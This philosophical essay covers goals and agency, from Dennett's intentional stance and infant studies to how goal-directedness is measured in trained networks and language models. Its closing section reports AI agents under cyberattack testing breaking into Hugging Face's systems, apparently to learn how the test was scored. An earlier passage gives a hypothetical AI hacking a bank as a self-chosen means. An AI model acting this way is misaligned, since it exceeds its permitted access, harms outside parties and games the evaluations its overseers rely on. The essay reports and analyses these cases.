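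$$\begin{aligned} \text{acting} &= \text{directing one's behaviour at a goal} \\ \text{directing one's behaviour at a goal} &= \text{acting as an agent} \end{aligned}$$

Talking about trying doesn't explain how an action is directed at a goal, because trying to turn on a light is arguably just doing something directed at turning it on. Desire may not explain it either. Tugby doubts that we can explain how a mental state is about something without relying on teleology. If a desire for health is by its nature a state directed at getting healthy, then mentalism explains one kind of directedness by another.

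Anyone who claims that goals need an agent, and means this as more than a definition, has to say what an agent is without mentioning goals.

One way out of the circle is to start with goals. Bennett treats "goal" as the general category and "desire" and "intention" as kinds within it, which reverses Woodfield's order. He thinks a good theory of goals in general matters far more than the exact point at which a goal becomes a desire.

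In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett thinks we should reject a goal when one physical explanation covers everything the goal was supposed to explain. For example, a thermostat keeps a room close to 68 degrees Fahrenheit because its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, and a single mechanism explains both facts without mentioning 68 degrees as a goal. A fox is different because killing and climbing may have nothing in common except that they lead to food. A bacterium's swimming depends on one fairly simple mechanism, so the bacterium may not have a goal by this test, although it does on the organisational account.

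The feedback and selection accounts also avoid this circularity, because they define a goal or a function without using the idea of an agent. McShea and Babcock, who explain wanting as a kind of field, avoid it too. The organisational account treats a bacterium as an agent, but it identifies the agent by its self-maintaining parts, not by its goals. All these accounts have other difficulties.

Davidson's formula mentions only desires, beliefs and causes, so it too avoids circularity, as long as "in the right way" can be defined without mentioning goals. The climber example suggests that it can't, since she lacks control over her hand. A causalist could avoid the circle by borrowing an account of control from the theory of feedback. But some goal-directedness would then be more basic than desire, so the causalist would have to give up mentalism to save the causal theory of action.

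Woodfield needs an account of desire that doesn't rely on goals. He can't define desires by how they feel, because the woman may feel nothing in particular about her health while she walks for it. Millikan offers a better account, in which past selection gives a desire the function of helping to bring about what is desired. Löhrer doubts that selection can explain why people write poems or meet friends in cafés. Millikan can answer that evolution didn't have to favour a desire to write poems, only a capacity to form new desires and act on them. If this works, a mentalist can explain goals by desires without circularity, but the explanation of desires would end with natural selection, which isn't a mind.

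Wilson and Sehon avoid this problem by taking directing behaviour at a goal to be basic, rather than reducing it to something else. Stoutland reports that Sehon uses his two principles to decide which things are agents. Sehon says that plants, heat-seeking missiles and wasps are not agents, because we can explain their behaviour fully without supposing that anything is of value to them. He counts a cat as an agent because its behaviour is complicated enough to show that it values being fed and let outside. On this view, every irreducible goal belongs to an agent, but only because an agent is defined as something whose behaviour such goals explain. Daniel Dennett also ties being an agent to the success of such explanations, though he puts more weight on how well they help an observer predict behaviour.

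## How observers attribute goals

Someone playing against a chess program wants to predict its next move and usually can't do so by studying its circuits. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three strategies, or stances, the player could use. Dennett's theory of goals and beliefs developed from the question of which strategy works.

### Three ways to predict a chess program

From the *physical stance*, an observer predicts what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. She could in principle predict the computer's move by tracing the currents through it, but there are far too many to follow. This stance is more useful when something goes wrong, as when she predicts that an unplugged computer will do nothing.

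From the *design stance*, she ignores the physics and assumes every part will work as designed. If she knows the program's instructions, she can work through them to find its move. Dennett points out that this stance already relies on functions, since it divides a machine into parts by what they are for.

Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complicated for their own designers to predict in this way. A human opponent did better to use the *intentional stance*, which means assuming that the program has certain goals and information and working out its most rational move. The commentator who said that the program gave up a rook in order to force mate was using this stance. If she had used it one move earlier, she might have predicted the sacrifice. Such predictions fail whenever the program plays badly.

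In 1971 Dennett said that we can predict a chess program's moves by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He didn't claim that the program really had them. We could call them "Intentional whatnots" instead and make the same predictions.

### Whatever the strategy predicts

Ten years later, Dennett (1981) went further in *True Believers*, holding that a system has beliefs if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour, and that there is nothing more to having them. He treats desires the same way. On his view, if we can reliably predict a chess program's behaviour by supposing that it wants to win, then it does want to win.

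Dennett answers the objection that this strategy would apply to everything by pointing out that it gives us no new predictions about a lectern. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, but we already knew that it would stay put and chose its desires to match. He does say that the strategy works on clams, thermostats and apple trees, and even a little on lightning. An electrician told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking a worse one, and this advice helped him protect a water pump.

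Similarly, Fermat could predict light's path into water by treating light as if it wanted to arrive as soon as possible. However, Dennett requires that the strategy predict a system's behaviour "voluminously" as well as reliably. Attributing this goal to light lets us predict which way it will bend and very little else, and we can predict the bending just as easily with Snell's law.

Dennett describes a difference of degree between systems that really have beliefs and those we merely find it handy to describe that way. He refuses to sort them into two groups because he thinks the task would be endless unless someone drew an arbitrary line. An ordinary thermostat could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it differently, so nothing in it is specifically about heat. If engineers gave it a camera that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography,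 and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel, each addition would leave fewer other jobs that the same device could do. Eventually we couldn't think of any, and then, he says, the device would have beliefs about the particular room it heats.

This helps with the thermostat beside the radiator, whose goal could be either a warm room or a warm metal strip. On Dennett's view, there may be no fact about which goal the simple device has. The improved device would detect people shivering on the far side of the room and turn up the heating, so we would predict its behavior much better by supposing that its goal is a warm room. The feedback account did not offer a similar explanation of why an animal's goals are usually more definite than a thermostat's.

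### Real and as-if intentionality

John Searle thinks this approach ignores a difference in kind. Philosophers use the word *intentionality* for the property of being about something, as the belief that it is raining is about the weather. Jafarov (2019), in *Intentionality and Perception*, explains that Searle distinguishes three notions of it. Mental states have *intrinsic* intentionality. The sentence "It is raining" has only *derived* intentionality, which comes from speakers using it to express what they think. We ascribe *as-if* intentionality to an apple tree when we say that it has concluded too soon that spring is here. The tree behaves as if it had a belief, but on Searle's view it doesn't have one.

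If Searle is right, successful prediction cannot turn as-if intentionality into intrinsic intentionality. Searle (1980) argues in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that a person could carry out every step of a program and still lack the intentionality the program was supposed to produce. We can apply his argument to chess. Someone who has never heard of the game could run the chess program by hand, changing rows of numbers according to written instructions. An opponent in another room would predict the moves by supposing that somebody wants to give checkmate, but the person running the program would have no such desire. Searle concludes that designing a program is not enough to create intentionality, and that a machine would also need causal powers equal to those of the brain.

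A defender of Dennett can say that the opponent is predicting the whole arrangement of person, instructions and numbers. The person is only one part of it, and a part can lack a goal that the whole has, just as no single nerve cell in the walker's brain wants to be healthy. Searle's example doesn't refute this reply, but the reply doesn't show that the whole arrangement wants anything unless we already accept that predictability is enough for having a goal.

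Searle later argued that an unconscious state has intrinsic intentionality only if it could in principle become conscious. This gives mentalists about goals a clear criterion. The woman who works a sweet wrapper loose without noticing would count as wanting to be rid of it, because she could notice, while a bacterium presumably would not count as wanting anything. Dennett regards consciousness as an advanced development, not the foundation of all intentionality. Predicting a bacterium's behavior by attributing goals to it can't settle this disagreement, because Searle can make the same predictions and call the goals as-if.

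### Patterns that are there anyway

Dennett's main reply is that the intentional stance picks out something real. He imagines Martians who can predict the movement of every particle on Wall Street without attributing beliefs to anyone. They foresee exactly how a broker's fingers will move when he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But they miss a pattern unless they see that very different movements would have had the same effect on the market. Taylor's law about animals relied on a similar pattern.

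In the same essay, a woman answers the phone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss home, and asks him to pick up some wine. A human listener predicts that within an hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way. The human's ability to predict this from one phone call looks like magic to him.

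Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, says more exactly when a pattern is real. His example is a picture of 900 black and white dots that form five black squares, with some of the dots wrong. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. The squares are a real pattern if there is a shorter way to describe the same picture, for example by describing perfect squares and then listing the errors. If each dot has a chance $q$ of being wrong, information theory tells us that the errors take, on average, at least

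$$900\left[-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)\right] \text{ bits.}$$

Specifying the errors takes about 73 bits if 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, and about 730 bits if a quarter are. Describing the squares adds only a little. If half the dots are wrong, the errors alone take 900 bits, so describing the squares saves nothing and no pattern remains.

He then applies this idea to a chess player in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each either on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell goes off. This rule determines everything that happens. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough grid can contain a computer, and a computer can play chess. To predict its next move from the rule, an observer would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who realised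 that the cells were playing chess could instead predict that the computer would make the best move, and she would often be right.

The rule of the Game of Life includes nothing about goals, and everything in the grid follows that rule. If the chess player in the grid has a goal, it is a pattern in what the rule produces. Dennett adds that a pattern is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every bit, "whether or not anyone can concoct" that description. Someone therefore has to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it would succeed doesn't depend on an observer. Bacteria would have been just as predictable before there was anyone to predict them. Kant's as-if judgement involved no such claim about what organisms are like.

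Two observers may also find different patterns in the same thing. In Dennett's example, Jones bets on a simple pattern with many exceptions, Brown bets on a complicated one with few, and both get rich. Neither has to be mistaken. Similarly, one observer might say that Joe turned up his radio to annoy his wife, and another that he did it to scare the cat. If both explanations predict his behaviour equally well, there may be no fact about which was his reason. Sehon thinks there must be such a fact, and most people would agree with him about their own reasons, though not always about other people's.

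Worley asked Sehon why explanations by goals work so well. Dennett answers that natural selection and engineers both tend to produce systems that act sensibly. But if selection is why goal-based predictions come true, a selection theorist can say that selection also gives the animal its goals, and that our predictions only help us discover them. The two views disagree about Swampman, an imaginary exact copy of Davidson that lightning produced by accident. We could predict Swampman's behavior as well as we could have predicted Davidson's, so by the test in *True Believers* he would have goals from his first minute, although he has no history of selection.

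Dennett could accept the argument for an agent almost unchanged. He says that a creature closely fitted to its surroundings has a representation of them, even if it is only implicit in the way the creature is organised, and he treats anything whose behaviour can be predicted from the intentional stance as a rational agent. On this view, anything with a goal is an agent, but even a clam counts as one, so the view doesn't support the claim that goals need a mind in Searle's sense.

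### Triangles, circles and obstacles

When we use the intentional stance, we treat a thing as an agent to predict what it will do. Psychologists have studied whether people also have to think of an agent to see a goal. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of a few moving geometric shapes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the viewers saw a story of pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. The experiment shows that adults readily think of moving shapes as agents, but it doesn't show that they must do so to see a goal, because the shapes moved much as people do when they chase and hide.

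The psychologist Justin Barrett, who studies religion, offers one explanation of this readiness. According to Freire and colleagues, he thinks humans evolved to detect agents too easily because missing one is more harmful than imagining one. Suppose running from a rustling bush uses 1 unit of energy, and ignoring a real predator does as much harm as losing 500 units. Running is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 500. People who followed this rule would live longer, even though nearly all their alarms would be false.

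If Barrett is right, a vivid impression that something is an agent is poor evidence that it is one. But a bacterium swimming towards food could still have a goal.

Infants are useful here because they know little about minds. In 1995 György Gergely and colleagues showed one-year-olds an animation in which a small circle repeatedly jumped over an obstacle to reach a larger circle. They then showed the infants two films without the obstacle. In one, the small circle made the same jump as before, though it no longer needed to, and in the other it went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, which suggests that it surprised them. If they had learned only how the circle moved, the straight path should have surprised them more. Infants who had first seen the circle jump with nothing in its way did not look longer at the jump.

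The circles in that film moved by themselves, so infants might have thought the circles were alive. In 1999 Gergely Csibra and colleagues therefore left out such signs of agency, and infants still seemed to expect the moving shape to take the direct route.

Gergely and Csibra explain these results by a *teleological stance*. An infant who takes it connects an action (the jump), a situation (the obstacle) and an end (reaching the other circle), and expects the action to be an efficient way of reaching the end in that situation. If she knows two of the three, she can work out the third. For example, if she saw the jump but not what lay under it, she could infer that something was in the way. Unlike the intentional stance, the teleological stance doesn't involve attributing beliefs or desires. In *Teleology and mentalizing in the explanation of action*, Peters (2019) describes Gergely and Csibra's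 idea of a goal as cybernetic, since it means the state that a system is built to end up in under different circumstances. This is close to what Braithwaite meant by plasticity, with the added requirement of efficiency.

These experiments give some support to the view that people can see a goal before they can think about beliefs, but they don't show that infants can see one without any idea of an agent. Even when a film leaves out signs of agency, an infant may supply an agent herself, perhaps by seeing the circle as something like a minimal agent. How long she looks at the film doesn't show how she thinks about it.

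### Where will she look?

Once children can answer questions, psychologists can test more directly whether they think about beliefs. In the false-belief task, which Peters describes, a girl puts a toy in one box and leaves the room. While she is away, someone moves the toy to a second box. The experimenter asks children where the girl will look when she comes back. Three-year-olds consistently say the second box, where the toy is. From about age four, most children correctly say the first.

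The psychologist Josef Perner and the philosopher Johannes Roessler think the younger children's mistake is reasonable. The children say that the girl will go where she has good reason to go, given where the toy is, rather than choosing a random place such as under the kitchen table. On this theory, a three-year-old explains an action by the facts that a result is worth having and that the action will bring it about. The child can understand that the girl wants the toy without thinking of wanting as a state of mind, since she may think only that the girl needs it.

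Perner and Roessler also call this way of thinking teleology, but in their account children see a goal as good or desirable. In Gergely and Csibra's account, infants need only see where the action leads. Bedau raised a similar disagreement in philosophy when he said that Wright's formula left out value.

A child who explains actions only by facts cannot explain a mistake. When the girl goes to the empty box, the toy's actual location gives her no reason to go there. Perner and Roessler say that at about four, children begin to consider what would be a good reason from the girl's perspective. They might think, for example, that if the toy were still in that box, she would have good reason to look there. Perner and Roessler deny that thinking this way requires the concept of a belief.

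Peters mentions evidence that might undermine this account. In versions of the task that measure where infants look instead of asking them questions, researchers found some sign that even seven-month-olds understand false beliefs. If so, the infants who watched the jumping circle may have been thinking about its beliefs after all. But Peters adds that there are now doubts about whether such findings can be replicated, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on them.

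### How adults explain one another

Perner and his colleagues think that adults still mostly explain actions by facts and think about beliefs only in unusual cases. If someone asks why a woman on a platform has started to run, we say that her train is leaving, and we don't usually mention what she believes. They give the example of a baker who gets up at three because his bread has to be ready by seven. When we decide whether to leave for a meeting, we check the clock rather than our beliefs about the time. If a girl asked us where to find her toy, we would tell her where it is, because telling her where she thinks it is wouldn't help.

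Peters answers that explaining what someone else did differs from deciding what to do or giving advice. He also offers a test for hidden assumptions. It makes sense to say that the woman is running because that is the way to catch her train, but it sounds very odd to add "but she doesn't believe it". He concludes that the explanation implicitly ascribes the belief to her.

The test shows only that the explanation depends on her having the belief. It would be just as odd to say that a man fell because he slipped but gravity wasn't acting on him. Yet a child who says he fell because he slipped need not be thinking about gravity. By Perner and Roessler's account, a three-year-old who says the woman is running because the train is leaving wouldn't be thinking about beliefs at all. An adult would notice the problem if someone raised it, but that doesn't show what the adult was thinking beforehand.

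Peters also relies on experiments by Bertram Malle, Joshua Knobe and colleagues, who asked people to explain many kinds of behaviour. They classed an answer as a *reason explanation* if it gave a belief or desire on which the person acted. Across five studies, with more than 700 participants and 6,000 explanations, people gave reason explanations about 80 per cent of the time for their own actions and 60 per cent of the time for other people's. Most of the other explanations cited background causes, such as that John didn't vote because he was lazy.

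Whether these figures favour Peters depends on how the answers are classified. The researchers counted "Jane called her husband because she was late for dinner" as a reason explanation, although it doesn't mention a belief, and answers like this were more common than those that mentioned a mental state. Perner and Roessler would count the same answers as evidence for their own view. Peters replies that these answers fail his test if we add that Jane didn't believe she was late. The experiments therefore support him only as far as his test does.

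His second argument depends less on the test. If we explained ourselves and others by the same public facts, we should explain both in the same way. In six experiments, Malle and colleagues found that we don't. People gave more reasons for their own actions than for other people's, and when they explained others, they mentioned desires more often and beliefs less often. Knowing the other person well didn't change this, but observers who were asked to make the person look good gave almost as many reasons as people gave for themselves.

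This is a problem for the view that adults explain actions by facts alone. Peters concedes that it is less of a problem for the version in which we consider facts from the other person's perspective, since taking someone else's perspective requires more effort than taking one's own. He also allows that we may rely partly on ideas about what is worth doing to work out what people believe and want. Sehon's two principles for finding a person's purpose would fit this mixed view, because they involve both the agent's beliefs and the value of her goals.

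Both sides accept that the woman on the platform has beliefs and a goal, but they disagree about whether we think of her beliefs when we explain why she is running. Experiments on explanation could settle that question, but they could not show whether she has a goal because of her beliefs.

### What pointed rocks are for

People also attribute purposes to things that aren't doing anything. The psychologist Deborah Kelemen asked children why some rocks are pointed. Young children often chose the explanation that the points stop animals from sitting on the rocks over the one that bits of material had built up over time. Education makes such answers less common, but it may not remove the tendency behind them. In 2009, Kelemen and Evelyn Rosset asked adults to judge explanations like "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Adults who had to answer quickly accepted more mistaken explanations.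 In 2013, Kelemen and colleagues found that time pressure had the same effect on professional scientists.

Spinoza would have expected this, since he thought people project their own purposes onto nature. Kelemen has suggested that children may be "intuitive theists", who treat natural things as if somebody had made them for a reason. If so, people see a purpose in a pointed rock because they already have a maker in mind, at least vaguely. But someone who finds it natural to say that rocks are pointed for a reason may instead come to believe in a maker because the reason seems to require one. Even if people who believe in a maker accept more explanations of this kind, that alone wouldn't show which came first. A person short of time may also agree, without any thought of a maker, that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe, simply because trees do produce oxygen and animals do need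 it.

Kelemen's experiments can't show which things have purposes, because the experimenters have to decide that before they can count mistakes. They score it as wrong to say that rocks are pointy so that animals won't sit on them, because geologists can explain a rock's shape without mentioning animals. Many biologists would accept as right the similar answer that roses have thorns so that animals won't eat them. A person who gives both answers may be thinking the same way each time, but natural selection shaped only the thorns.

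In 2013 bethany ojalehto, Sandra Waxman and Douglas Medin questioned whether experimenters were interpreting the answers correctly. Most of the evidence came from people in Western societies, where people naturally hear "rain is for plants" as a claim about what someone designed rain to do. In many Indigenous communities, they argue, people pay closer attention to how living things and their surroundings depend on one another. Someone who says that rain is for plants may be describing what rain does for plants, without any thought of a designer.

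There is other evidence that culture affects how people see minds in things. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Nicolas Spatola and colleagues, who showed people examples of humans interacting with robots and asked how plausible various interpretations were. Among East Asian participants, those who believed more strongly in spirits in nature were readier to ascribe thought to the robots, but no readier to ascribe emotion. Among Western participants, the reverse was true. Robots are different from rain, so this doesn't show that ojalehto and colleagues are right about the plants. To test their proposal, researchers would have to ask people what they mean by "for". Someone who thinks rain is for plants but would fall just the same without them is not explaining the rain by its result, and agrees with Aristotle's opponent about the rain and the corn.

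## The goals of machines

A machine usually has makers with purposes of their own, so "the machine's goal is G" can mean three things. The people who made or use the machine may want G. The machine's parts may be as they are because they succeeded in bringing about G in the past. Or the machine's present behaviour may be organised around G, so that it would act differently if G required it. In a good chess program, the goal is winning in all three senses, so the differences are easy to overlook.

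### The cheese, the sponge and the corner

Suppose engineers want a program that steers a simulated mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. They use a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. A training program scores the network's attempts at thousands of mazes and adjusts the settings to make moves that led to a good score more likely. To keep the scoring simple, the engineers have it award a point whenever the mouse touches something yellow. In these mazes, only the cheese is yellow, and it is always in the top right corner.

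The engineers then stop adjusting the settings and try a new maze. The cheese is at the bottom left, a yellow sponge lies in the middle, and the top right corner is empty. The network steers the mouse to the empty corner. When the engineers put a wall in the way, it steers around the wall to the same corner. So the engineers want the mouse to reach the cheese, training rewarded touching yellow things, and the network's behaviour is organised around reaching the top right corner.

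This network is hypothetical, but Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported a real case in 2022. They trained a network on a video game in which a coin was always at the end of each level. The network learned to reach the end of the level, and it often ran past the coin when the coin was somewhere else.

The three descriptions of the maze network answer different questions, and none is wrong. The engineers' intentions are the standard for judging whether the program is faulty. What training rewarded explains why the network has these settings, and the goal of reaching the corner helps predict where the mouse will go next.

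### Whether training gives parts functions

Garson extends the selected-effect theory to nerve connections that outlast their rivals, and his version seems to cover some training too. At a fork in the maze, the network gives each direction a probability. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the tendencies to turn left and right compete, as Garson requires. If rewards raise the chance of turning right from 0.5 to 0.95, the chance of turning left falls to 0.05.

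But training differs from natural selection in that it usually adjusts a single network, rather than making many and discarding the worst. The training program calculates how a small change in each setting would affect the score, then changes all the settings accordingly. A strict selection theorist could therefore deny that the settings have selected effects. Wright's formula for functions is easier to satisfy, because it requires only that a thing be there because of what it does. By this formula, if part of the maze network responds to walls, and training gave it its present settings because responding to walls improved the score, then its function is to detect walls.

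A network can have parts with functions and still have no goal. Suppose training had produced a list of memorised moves for each maze. Each list would be there because it led the mouse to something yellow. But if someone moved a wall by one square, the mouse would walk into it and stay there, so the network would have neither persistence nor plasticity.

The same caution applies to a *language model*, a network first trained to predict the next word in text that people have written. Training rewards accurate prediction, and some part of the model may have the function of keeping track of open quotation marks. It doesn't follow that the model has the goal of predicting accurately. A system with that goal might steer its conversations towards repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Training on existing text never rewarded such steering, because the model's predictions couldn't change the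 text.

### Agents and devices

To find out what a machine's present behaviour is organised around, some researchers have turned Dennett's intentional stance into mathematics. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing the same behaviour. A "device" follows rules that connect inputs directly to outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An "agent" does whatever best serves some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. If an observer starts out thinking the two equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

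$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of the behaviour if the system is an agent of some kind, and $M_d$ its probability if the system is a device.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went in circles for 25 steps, the device description was more than 200 million times as probable as the agent description. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was about 900 times as probable as the device description. That ratio rose to nearly 100,000 to 1 when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon only 36 steps away. The route was inefficient, but the balloon was hard to reach, so a simple rule was unlikely to have led the triangle there.

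One result depended heavily on which agents the observer considered. The triangle headed for one balloon, turned back before reaching it and went to another. The device description was about a trillion times as probable as the agent description if the observer assumed that an agent never changes its goal, but the agent description was more probable by an even larger factor if the observer allowed changes of goal. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence, and call the result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases.

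### Acting differently if actions had different effects

A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to argue that we should look at what a system would do in other circumstances as well as what it does. The paper defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt how they act if their actions affected the world differently.

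In their example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. Because of some ice, it ends up where it meant to go with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7$$

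and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. Now suppose the ice gets worse and $p$ falls to 0.25. The mouse should now choose left, because it will probably slip to the right, where the cheese is likely to be. A mouse that switches once it has had a chance to learn about the ice is an agent by this definition. A mouse that always chooses right isn't, even though it did equally well before the ice changed.

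Kenton and colleagues conclude from this definition that a trained network is generally not an agent on its own, but that the whole training process is. If the engineers reversed the controls after training, so that the command "left" moved the mouse right, the maze network would send the mouse into walls, because its settings no longer change. If they had reversed the controls before training, training would have produced different settings. Kenton and colleagues likewise say that a thermostat is not an agent on its own but is part of one that includes its designers, who would have built it differently if they had known that the heater cools the room.

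This verdict fits the maze network, which cannot detect that the controls have changed, but it may not fit recent language models. A model with fixed settings can adjust its output when given instructions saying that two commands have been swapped.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. They measure how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a certain goal, more or less competently, than by guessing at random. A prediction's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.

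Take a mouse that moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, when it could go either towards it or away. The best prediction for a fairly competent cheese-seeker gives these two moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while a random guess gives each 0.5. The mouse's score is therefore

$$\left(0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2\right) - \ln 0.5 = -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.$$

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that goes *away* from the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that goes towards it 80 per cent of the time, because its behaviour is just as likely to be related to the cheese.

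The method can also suggest a goal that differs from the one the designers specified. MacDermott and colleagues calculated the best way to cross a small grid with a cliff and a wind, then made the task easier by counting more squares as success. The score for the specified goal fell, because reaching one of many squares is weaker evidence of aiming at them all. But the best route always led to the nearest of these squares, so the behaviour still looked strongly directed at the nearest ones alone.

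MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that this measure has limits. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so measuring how far a language model aims at producing its own text would tell us little. The score also covers only the situations in which someone has observed the system. In the training mazes, "reach the cheese" and "reach the top right corner" would get the same score. Only a maze that separates the cheese from the corner could show which goal predicts the network's behaviour.

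### Ability and effort in language models

A system may fail to reach a goal because it isn't pursuing the goal or because it isn't able to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it by

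$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities} - \text{random result}}.$$

In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement was slightly inaccurate, so a careful builder would take several. A separate task tested how accurately the model could measure a block when that was its only task. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the model's measuring ability would allow an average of 16.2, and its towers actually average 15.9. The model has then gained 0.9 centimetres over random towers out of a possible 1.2, so its score is 0.75.

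Most of the eight models tested, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of a full score. Models often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Each model's score was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts meant to motivate it helped only somewhat. These models date from early 2025 or before, and much more capable ones have since replaced them, so the scores are no guide to current systems, though the distinction between ability and effort still applies.

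However, Everitt and colleagues measure how far a model uses its abilities for the goal that somebody gave it, so a low score doesn't show that the model has no goal at all. A model whose behaviour was organised around finishing quickly would also take too few measurements.

### Whether the observer decides

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They find conceptual and technical problems in the definition that MacDermott and colleagues use. They also think researchers who look for goals inside a network struggle to say what would count as one. They recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting systems.

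The triangle that turned back partly supports their case, because two observers with different assumptions reached opposite verdicts. But a measurement can depend on a choice without being a matter of opinion. A car's average speed depends on when we start and stop the clock, but once we choose those times, there is only one right answer. Likewise, someone has to decide whether to compare the cheese with the corner, but where the mouse goes when the cheese and the corner are apart doesn't depend on the observer. The objection is stronger when no one knows which goals to compare, because a goal nobody thought of won't appear in the results.

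Some recent work tries to avoid the problem by looking inside the system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success becomes weaker evidence of a system's aims as the system becomes more capable. A system may do what people want because doing so serves a different aim of its own.

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) likewise hold that behaviour alone can't show whether a system is an agent. They propose that an agent must at least be able to change how it processes information as a result of its own earlier activity. They place systems without memory in Class I, systems with memory but fixed rules in Class II, and systems whose rules adapt in Class III, the only class that could contain agents.

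Even this test requires some judgment. Kagan and colleagues put ordinary on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch on and off, in Class II. The difference may be that some thermostats have a simple memory, because they leave the heating unchanged while the temperature is between their two thresholds. Neither kind reaches Class III. But when something earlier in a conversation changes how a language model responds, it is less clear whether the model has changed its rules or is applying the same rules to a longer text.

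### Whether the goal is the machine's own

People disagree about whether a machine is an agent if its behaviour is organised around a goal. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks that it may be. He starts from Dennett's intentional stance, but he treats being explicable from that stance as evidence of agency rather than all there is to it. Physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much, and he thinks we should believe in a system's agency for the same sort of reason, especially if we can't explain its behaviour well without goals.

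A critic can object that a description may be useful only because the observer is ignorant or in a hurry. List offers a better test than usefulness, which is whether a state is a *difference-making cause* of an action. A state passes if the system would not have acted without it, and would still have acted with it in other similar circumstances. Suppose researchers found a pattern inside the maze network that marked the top right corner. If they changed it to mark the bottom left, and the network then steered the mouse there in many different mazes, they would have good evidence that the pattern sets the goal, whether or not anyone found it convenient to talk about goals.

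Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that AI systems are tools without agency. He says an agent needs its own intention, an internal representation of the situation, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. In his view, AI systems get their "intentions" from outside, and talk of their agency draws attention away from the companies that build and use them. Freire and colleagues take a middle position, describing an "agentic tool" that can pursue specified goals with some independence, although its objectives remain grounded in human design and use.

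Rehak is right that a company doesn't escape responsibility by calling its product an agent. But his claim that AI systems lack internal representations is doubtful, because a 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, which List cites, found representations of places and dates inside language models. The argument from outside origins is also too strong as it stands, since a woman's love of music may come from her parents and her hunger from natural selection, but both are still hers.

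Rehak could reply that a person can question what her parents taught her, or, as Jonas does, that nothing is at stake for the machine. These are better reasons to deny that a goal belongs to a machine, but neither is about where the goal came from. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reports that Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros applied the conditions for minimal agency, including that a system have a norm of its own, and concluded that current language models are not agents.

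A machine can also acquire goals that nobody programmed. Fourie discusses *instrumental goals* of this kind, which are useful for reaching a programmed goal. If a user asks a system to make money and the system decides to hack a bank, hacking the bank is an instrumental goal that the system chose itself.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people about a story of this kind. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI system's causal role at about 80 and the user's at about 51. When the user had told the system to hack banks, the system's rating was 62 and the user's was 82. The system's rating did not change significantly when it had also chosen the end. These judgements suggest that people care more about who chose the means than about who set the original end, though they don't show who has a goal.

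### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for skill at cyberattacks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the attack seemed primarily motivated by understanding how the test's scoring worked, rather than by stealing the answers.

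METR's explanation is about what the agents' behaviour was organised around in July, not about what OpenAI wanted or how the agents were trained. OpenAI didn't want its agents to attack another company. Earlier training may well have rewarded agents for working out how a test was scored, but that would explain how they came to have such a goal, not whether they were pursuing it in July.

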